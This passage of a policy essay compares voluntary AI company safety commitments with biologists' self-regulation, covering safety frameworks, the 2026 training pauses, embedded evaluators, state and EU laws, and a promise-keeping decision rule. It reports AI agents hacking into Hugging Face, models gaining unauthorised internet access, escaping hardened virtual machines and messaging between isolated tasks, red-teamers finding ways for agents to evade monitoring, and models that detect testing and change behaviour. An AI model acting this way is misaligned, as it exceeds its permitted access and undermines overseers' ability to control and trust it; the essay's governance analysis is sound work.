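The scores can't show whether the commitments changed companies' behavior, since nobody scored the companies before they signed or compared them with companies that never did. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories scored higher because their business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, much of what the study recorded was companies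 doing what they would have done anyway.

### Frameworks after Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a framework is easier to check, because the only question is whether the framework exists. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In the version available in August 2025, it found that twelve companies' policies included measures to limit harm from released models, eleven included protection of model weights, and nine included capability thresholds.

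The thresholds matter most, since the promise to stop depends on them. By METR's count, eight of the sixteen companies that signed in Seoul had published thresholds about fifteen months after the summit, including most of the companies with the strongest models. A ninth company, Magic, had also published thresholds but was not among the original signatories. Counting headings is a generous test, though, because a vague threshold counts as much as a strict one.

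Companies can also rewrite their frameworks whenever they like, and they have changed them in both directions.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to allow that it might adjust its own requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*. OpenAI said it would make any such change cautiously. The revision also removed persuasion from the dangers OpenAI tracked under the framework, on the grounds that its rules for users were a better way to deal with it.

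Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. The new version dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped while careless ones continued, the world might be less safe. This is a serious argument, but it applied equally in 2023, when the company made the promise. By 2026 competition had become fiercer and the promise would have been harder to keep.

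By contrast, the later changes OpenAI has announced so far have mostly added requirements. In August 2026 it said it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework because its models were reaching the framework's highest thresholds. Most of the document dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that standard "aspirational". By November it also required a review before a model moved from research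 to use by staff, and another before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

The companies gave competition as the reason for loosening their promises. The tightening came after their own models had misbehaved.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did so during an internal test of their hacking skills. Over the next five months OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some training twice.

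| Company | When | What stopped | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that a new model might have critical hacking ability |
| Anthropic | Several weeks, disclosed by 2 September | Training of unreleased models | Two incidents reported in late July |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
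| Anthropic | At least six weeks, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | Better security and alignment; no incident |

OpenAI's first pause is the closest a written framework has come to stopping work. On 7 August the company decided that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking, the level at which its framework requires safeguards during development. It then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, which took roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), many Astra experiments and the largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold until they met a new security standard.

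But OpenAI had reasons to stop besides the framework. It had halted many experiments immediately after the break-in, before it reached its conclusion about Astra. Any company whose software had just attacked another firm would have had strong reasons to do the same, including lawsuits and angry customers. Because the break-in and the threshold came so close together, nobody can say how much of the August pause the framework caused.

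Anthropic at first seemed less inclined to stop. In mid-August it published a 186-page report and said that it would not have to pause its most capable models if the safeguards in the report were followed (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). About two weeks later it disclosed a pause of its own. In one of the incidents that led to the pause, a model called Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The model continued to believe it was in a simulation even after encountering evidence that it was on the live internet (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

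The companies also faced pressure from inside. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Some people in the industry credited the letter with the pauses. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

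OpenAI's second pause began when a research model exploited a misconfiguration and briefly reached the internet. The company had also just disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. A week into the pause, it delayed the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent at its tasks, and the company had to weigh that persistence against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

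OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. It had also set its strongest models to attack the new barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and pass messages between tasks meant to be isolated. By November the company could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of ordering it to halt.

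Anthropic's second halt is better evidence of voluntary restraint, because no incident forced it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. He said the company wanted time to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. He called a delay of six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

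Anthropic still had something to gain. Amodei used the same essay to propose legislation that would require similar care from competitors, and presented the company's own steps as a demonstration. Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had also gone public less than two weeks earlier. Investors may have preferred a company that looked careful, but they may equally have disliked the delay.

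The delay probably affected Anthropic's competitive position much more than the progress of AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which estimates that the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, mainly because Anthropic continued its other research while the large training run was on hold. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect, but even a one-week setback would be much shorter than the delay itself.

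Amodei also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The AI Futures Project expects this to matter more if Anthropic continues it, because it would slow the process by which AI speeds up AI research. It estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. It estimates that the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. These figures are model forecasts, and the group describes their uncertainty as high.

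Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is over whether to stop altogether. Amodei calls pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" because he believes authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement.

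Anthropic halted training twice in the year it dropped its old promise to pause, so the pauses did not depend on that promise. They seem to have come from incidents, staff pressure, hopes for legislation and the judgment of a few executives, all of which could change quickly.

### What outside evaluators can see

A company's safety claims are more convincing if outsiders can check them, but outsiders have gained access to models slowly. At the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the UK AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their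 models directly.

Testing a finished model reveals little about how a company trains it or monitors it in use. In October 2026 Anthropic went beyond such testing and gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

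OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

An earlier investigation suggests why such access is useful. Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that they had found several ways for an agent to avoid the system, and that reinforcement learning runs were not monitored when the testing began. In August OpenAI had written that its earlier monitoring focused especially on internal use of its models and on frontier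 reinforcement learning runs. A reader with only OpenAI's account would have had no reason to ask whether those runs were monitored, though the two accounts may refer to different dates or different runs.

All of this access still depends on the companies' consent. A bank examiner is backed by a regulator that can fine the bank or revoke its licence. METR can publish what it finds, but Anthropic or OpenAI could decide not to renew the arrangement. Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, which would remove the dependence on consent.

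### Which promises are now law

By December 2026 the European Union and California had binding rules on several of the same subjects, and New York's were about to begin.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | RAISE Act |
| Applies from | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
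| Testing | Developers must evaluate the most capable models and reduce serious risks | Developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and summaries of the results | Similar to California |
| Security of models | Must be adequate | Developers must publish how they protect unreleased weights | Similar to California |
| Serious incidents | Report without undue delay | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Report within 72 hours |
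| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The European law goes furthest, because it requires companies to reduce serious risks as well as describe them. A code of practice gives the details. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it obeys the law.

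The law has already changed what OpenAI puts in writing. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document on how it meets European and Californian rules, lists harmful manipulation among the risks OpenAI assesses, including the use of its models in influence operations. This overlaps with the persuasion risk that OpenAI dropped from its voluntary framework in April 2025. OpenAI very likely restored it because the European code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation. Under the European rules, OpenAI has also committed to reconsider its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Listing a risk does not guarantee that anyone tests for it well, but a regulator can now ask how the testing is done.

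California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them for failing to follow it, so the state enforces promises that the companies wrote themselves. This makes a precise promise riskier than a vague one, because a company that promises to stop at a measurable threshold could be fined for continuing, while one that promises to act "appropriately" runs little risk of a fine. A company may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's change of February 2026 came a few weeks after the law took effect.

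A $1 million fine is small for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but a lawsuit also brings publicity and forces a company to hand over documents. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

None of the three laws sets a level of capability at which a company must stop training, and neither state makes a company admit outside evaluators. The public still depends mostly on voluntary promises on both points. Some politicians in Washington want a federal law that would override the state laws, while Amodei argues that any federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

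## Which lessons carry over to AI commitments and which do not

No law yet specifies when an AI company must stop training a model. The companies have made promises about this that nobody enforces, which is roughly the position biologists were in in July 1974. The biologists kept their promise, but within seven months a funder was also monitoring them. How far their experience applies to AI depends on who, if anyone, could monitor AI companies in the same way.

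### Who could enforce a promise

| Route | In biology | Nearest equivalent for an AI company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscience | Researchers and doctors | Executives and technical staff | Most staff cannot stop a training run |
| Peer agreement | The Berg letter, the bird flu pause | Joint statements by rivals | Each company gains if the others stop |
| Funders | The Public Health Service and NIH | Investors | They want growth |
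| Journals | The medical editors' committee | None; large customers come closest | A developer can find other customers |
| Licences and suppliers | Isotopes, embryo licences, gene-editing patents | Chip makers and cloud companies | They have not asked for safety promises |
| Later law | The 1974 Act, China's 2021 ban | European, Californian and New York laws | None sets a point at which to stop |

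Conscience seems to have some effect inside AI companies, especially when a written policy backs it up. Anthropic hoped its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy would make its staff treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model, and on releasing the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had. To meet its own standard for models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, the company built better filters, and it switched on the full set of safeguards in May 2025. This is Anthropic's own account, and fear of lawsuits might have produced similar filters. But a written requirement at least gives an engineer grounds to object when a manager wants to launch early.

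On 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of each other, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The Berg letter had named two types of experiment, and a biologist could tell whether a planned experiment was one of them. A slower pace is much harder to check, because outsiders don't know how fast a company had intended to go.

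The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, had made an earlier and more precise appeal in March 2023, asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. No leading company announced a pause in response. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign the appeal, whereas Boyer and Cohen had both signed the Berg letter.

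Investors are a poor substitute for NIH, since an investor who insists on caution gives up part of the expected return. In *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the law professor Gary Marchant looks to insurers and business partners instead. He notes that some insurers required companies to manage nanotechnology risks as a condition of cover, and suggests the same for AI. That could work for a hospital or bank that uses AI, but the largest developers can bear most losses themselves, and no insurer could pay for the worst ones.

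An AI company puts its safety report on its own website, so nobody can refuse to publish it. A government that buys AI services could demand to see the report before signing a contract, which would give it power similar to a journal editor's. But the company could sell to someone else, much as most of the late-registered trials that *The BMJ* rejected were published in other journals.

Suppliers look more promising as enforcers of AI commitments. One Taiwanese manufacturer makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and a developer without its own data centres has to rent them. Since 2022 the US government has used this dependence to restrict chip sales to China on national security grounds. As far as anyone has reported, no chip maker or cloud company has threatened to cut off a customer for breaking a safety promise. Google designs chips, rents out computing power and trains frontier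 models, so as a supplier it would have to enforce its own promises.

The pattern of voluntary rules leading to later law has carried over best. Several governments now require frameworks like the ones companies first wrote voluntarily, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call those frameworks a foundation for the new laws. Unlike the Berg letter, AI companies' promises may also be enforceable under existing law. Marchant points out that the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, can act against deceptive business practices. It could therefore pursue a company that publicly commits to a code and then ignores it. The drawback is that cautious lawyers will advise companies to promise less.

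### A decision rule

A developer that considers only its own interests will keep a costly promise when

p × L > G

where p is the chance that someone detects a breach, L is the loss if they do, and G is the gain from breaking the promise.

The following two cases use invented numbers. In the first, a publicly funded biologist in late 1975 is tempted to run an experiment that NIH's interim rules forbid. In the second, an AI company has promised not to train its next model until certain safeguards are ready, and would lose six months by waiting. One unit is 1% of the laboratory's or company's annual income.

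| | Biologist, 1975 | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection (p) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Loss if caught (L) | 200 | 5 |
| Expected loss (p × L) | 160 | 2 |
| Gain from a breach (G) | 20 | 30 |
| Decision | Keeps the promise | Breaks it |

The biologist has to publish to get any credit, so a violation is likely to be detected, and the biologist could then lose two years of grants. The company can train a model without telling anyone. If it is caught, even the maximum European fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, is only 3 units on a scale where turnover is 100. Lost customers and staff make up the other 2 units of the 5-unit penalty.

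The loss differs between the two cases by a factor of 40, detection by a factor of 2, and the gain by a factor of 1.5. The gain would also differ enormously in dollars, but each decision depends on how the gain compares with the loss.

On these numbers, the company would keep its promise only if its rivals also paused and inspection improved. Better inspection alone would not be enough, because even if detection were certain, the company would lose 5 units and gain 30. Most of that gain comes from customers who would otherwise go to rivals. Suppose the rivals paused too and the gain fell to 3. The company would still cheat if the chance of detection stayed at 0.4, because its expected loss would be only 2. If inspectors raised the chance to 0.9, the expected loss would be 4.5 and the company would keep its promise.

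A regulator could also raise the loss by requiring the company to have a licence to operate. If losing the licence meant losing a full year's income, the expected loss would be 40 units even at the original chance of detection, more than the gain of 30.

The rule leaves out people who keep promises because they think they should, and the damage an accident could do to the company itself. For instance, no penalty for a breach can explain Anthropic's training delay of November 2026. The rule also depends on what the decision-maker expects. He Jiankui hoped for acclaim and did not foresee his prison sentence, so it could not deter him.

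### Where the comparison with biology is weakest

AI companies write their own commitments and can change them. Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Williams and Freund describe a footnote in the first version that let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless competitor. The second version extended this exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

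Williams and Freund came to think that Anthropic was right to drop a promise it probably would not have kept. A company can also limit its own freedom to revise its commitments. OpenAI says that before adjusting its requirements in response to a rival, it would confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Professional bodies revise their rules too, as the stem cell society did with the fourteen-day limit, but a laboratory that wanted to grow embryos for longer could not change the limit by itself.

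Competition makes restraint harder, and it was Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow development without help from regulators. Biologists also competed fiercely, but the University of California team that destroyed its insulin bacteria and started again lost less than twelve weeks. An AI company that falls behind may lose the income it needs to train its next model. The argument from competition is also convenient, because every company can make it and then none stops.

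The forbidden act is harder to identify in AI than in embryo research. An embryologist knows whether she has transferred an embryo to a womb, but Anthropic found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models appear before such trials finish. Anthropic's old policy also gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

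Embryos also develop gradually, but the Warnock committee still drew a line that anyone could check. Legislators have tried something similar for AI by setting thresholds for the amount of computation used to train a model. European law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risks, and California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶. Computation is fairly easy to measure but is only a rough guide to danger, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less of it.

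Moral revulsion is also weaker in AI. Scientists condemned He Jiankui almost immediately, and he lost his job within two months. Few people feel similar revulsion at a training run that starts before a security review. Some observers lost trust in Anthropic when it dropped its promise to pause, but the company still went public that November. But disgust had little to do with the Berg letter. The biologists of 1974 feared infecting themselves and other people, and AI researchers who fear losing control of their systems may have a similar motive.

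### Where AI companies should be easier to hold to a promise

A small number of companies build the most capable models, and Grace reports that the astronomer Martin Rees suspects the small size of the field made agreement easier in the 1970s. The obvious objection is that Chinese companies might not agree to pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week pause by American companies fits easily within that lead, but a two-year pause would need Chinese agreement.

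Frontier training is also hard to hide. He Jiankui needed a modest laboratory and a clinic that did not scrutinise his work, whereas a frontier developer needs a huge number of chips and a data centre with its own large electricity supply. These requirements mainly make the initial training of a large model easier to detect. Once the weights exist, a thief can copy them, and modifying a finished model takes far less computing power.

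AI companies also have many employees who could speak out, as those who signed the open letter on slowing development did. Anthropic gives staff an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations, and each year an outside party reviews whether the company followed its main procedures. California's law protects some employees who report serious dangers. But many employees own shares in their companies, which may discourage them from speaking out, and a company can receive a complaint through an internal channel and change nothing, as the Public Health Service did when Peter Buxtun objected to the Tuskegee study.

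Finally, AI commitments have named signatories, so Wang and colleagues could score sixteen companies on their White House promises. Nobody could score biologists this way on the UN cloning declaration. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, had the six highest scores. Peer pressure within the forum may have helped, or the companies that already cared most about safety may have joined it. Naming a company achieves little if the promise has little to do with its work. Wang and colleagues point out that some signatories promised to protect model weights although they mostly did not develop models.

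### The argument over Asilomar as a model

In 2015, Grace studied Asilomar to find out whether people had ever dealt successfully with a danger like the one AI might pose. Some people thought AI safety work was unpromising for six reasons. The danger was unfamiliar, hard to predict and at least fifteen years away. Few eminent scientists were worried, the remedies would be of little use if the danger never appeared, and nobody could safely learn from mistakes. Grace concluded that the recombinant DNA case shared most of these features to some degree. The clearest differences were that many leading biologists were worried and that the experiments they worried about were already possible.

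Both differences have since narrowed. By September 2026 the heads of the leading AI laboratories were calling for a slower pace, and the break-in at Hugging Face involved agents that already existed. Judged by Grace's list, Asilomar resembles the AI problem more closely now than it did in 2015.

AI research, however, has become more commercial than early recombinant DNA research was. Grace thinks low commercial involvement may have helped the biologists at first, and Rees suspects that stronger competition would make a similar consensus harder to reach today. Berg took a similar view of AI, according to Quartz. Most recombinant DNA researchers worked in public institutions and could meet and say what they thought, but most AI scientists work for private companies.

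Grace's study found that companies followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily and had more money for safety than universities did. This is only partly reassuring for AI commitments, because the guidelines mostly covered how to do the work safely and seldom ruled it out.

Grace also asks how much partial success is worth. Suppose a dangerous organism escapes from a laboratory about once a month and precautions halve the risk. The precautions halve the harm if the organism causes stomach aches, but they delay the disaster by only about a month if the first escape would destroy civilisation. A declaration that prevents one of two attempts to produce an edited baby has prevented half the harm. An AI promise that restrains half the companies might also halve the harm from ordinary accidents, but it would mainly delay a catastrophe that any one company could cause. The delay could still be valuable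 if governments used it to reach an agreement.

Other writers object to Asilomar as a model because of who took part. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute invited AI researchers and entrepreneurs to the same conference centre, where they agreed on 23 voluntary principles. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) argues that this repeated Asilomar's main fault of letting the people developing a technology decide what the public should worry about. The paper cites a workshop held twenty-five years after the original Asilomar meeting, which many of the first organisers attended. Participants agreed that the model no longer suited biotechnology, because opinion had polarised and commercial interests had created conflicts. In an essay for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, Hurlbut writes that scientific self-regulation may secure autonomy in the short run but has ultimately produced "reactive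 distrust".

Berg and Baltimore both told Grace that the 1975 meeting succeeded largely because it kept to scientific questions. The anniversary summit in 2025 produced 27 "entreaties" on the governance of biotechnology, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released* (2025). Wider participation may well make such texts more legitimate, but checking whether anybody had followed all 27 would be much harder than checking whether a laboratory had stopped two types of experiment. For AI, legislators and the public could decide which risks are acceptable, and specialists could then write the tests.

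Scholars of soft law are more interested in enforcement. Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes on AI worldwide and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring they delivered what they promised. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant argues that the effective programmes have credible indirect enforcement and seem legitimate to the people they affect. Marchant still prefers soft law to waiting for legislators, because they move too slowly for the technology, but concedes that it is hard to make companies follow guidelines that reduce their profits.

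California's experience supports part of this argument. In 2018 its legislature passed a resolution supporting the 23 Asilomar AI principles. The resolution imposed no duties, though Marchant cites it as a sign that soft law was becoming binding. Seven years later the legislature passed a binding law that drew on the companies' safety frameworks, which contained procedures that legislators could copy.

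Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, is more pessimistic. Rost compared six ways of governing AI, from court rules on sentencing software to the frontier companies' promises, and rated the promises the weakest design. Rost also points out that recent models, unlike embryos, can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, so publishing more test results may not improve oversight much. An inspector who only needs to know whether a training run has started can avoid this problem by checking the data centre. The ratings are one analyst's judgment, and Rost accepts that six cases cannot show whether the problems with oversight come from powerful models or from weak institutions.

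### Designing better promises

A promise should define exactly what it forbids. Inspectors could check compliance with the fourteen-day limit on growing human embryos by counting days, but the UN cloning declaration contained nothing they could check. Wang and colleagues recommend that each AI commitment state its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. For example, a company could promise not to begin a training run above a stated amount of computation until an outside tester had confirmed a list of security measures. Someone could catch the company breaking that promise, but it would be nearly impossible to catch it breaking a promise to train models responsibly. An exact limit may turn out to be set in the wrong place, as many scientists now think the fourteen-day limit is, but people can argue about moving it.

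A gatekeeper should also check that the promise is being met, preferably before the work starts. The Public Health Service did this with its 1966 rule on grants, whereas medical editors usually saw a trial only after it had finished. In AI, a contract for chips or computing power comes before training, while a safety report usually comes afterwards. A cloud company could require proof of the promised safeguards before providing the computing power for a very large run. Developers with their own data centres would need a public licensing body instead.

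People who learn of a planned breach should have a duty to report it and a named office to call. The people who knew about He Jiankui's plans had neither. California and New York require AI companies to report serious incidents, but those reports may come after the harm has happened. A company could oblige its staff and embedded evaluators to tell an outside body if they learn that it is about to break its framework. Reports should be confidential at first, because some will be mistaken.

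Nobody should be able to certify their own compliance. He Jiankui decided for himself that he had met the National Academies' criteria, and AI companies mostly judge their own compliance too. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic as "grading its own homework", because version 3.0 of its policy required outside review of a risk report only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic replied that few organisations were able to do more. The access it has since given METR is an improvement, but it still depends on Anthropic's consent.

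Wang and colleagues also propose that companies report, six months after making a promise, what they had done and whether they would have done it anyway. The second answer would need checking against the company's earlier plans, but no one has even collected the answers systematically.

Finally, a promise should come with a date for turning it into law. China's ban on implanting edited embryos had no penalty for more than fifteen years, until a scandal led to a criminal statute. The White House commitments set no deadline for the regulations that were to replace them. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the legislation Amodei proposed in his November 2026 essay, which would cover risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. If the companies tied their promises to a date for such a law, legislators could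 not cite the promises indefinitely as a reason to wait.

Congress ignored the 1997 recommendation to ban the cloning of children and might also miss this deadline, so the AI commitments should stay in force until a law replaces them. An early law might also make today's mistakes hard to correct. The NIH rules on recombinant DNA avoided this problem because NIH could revise them without a new act of Congress.
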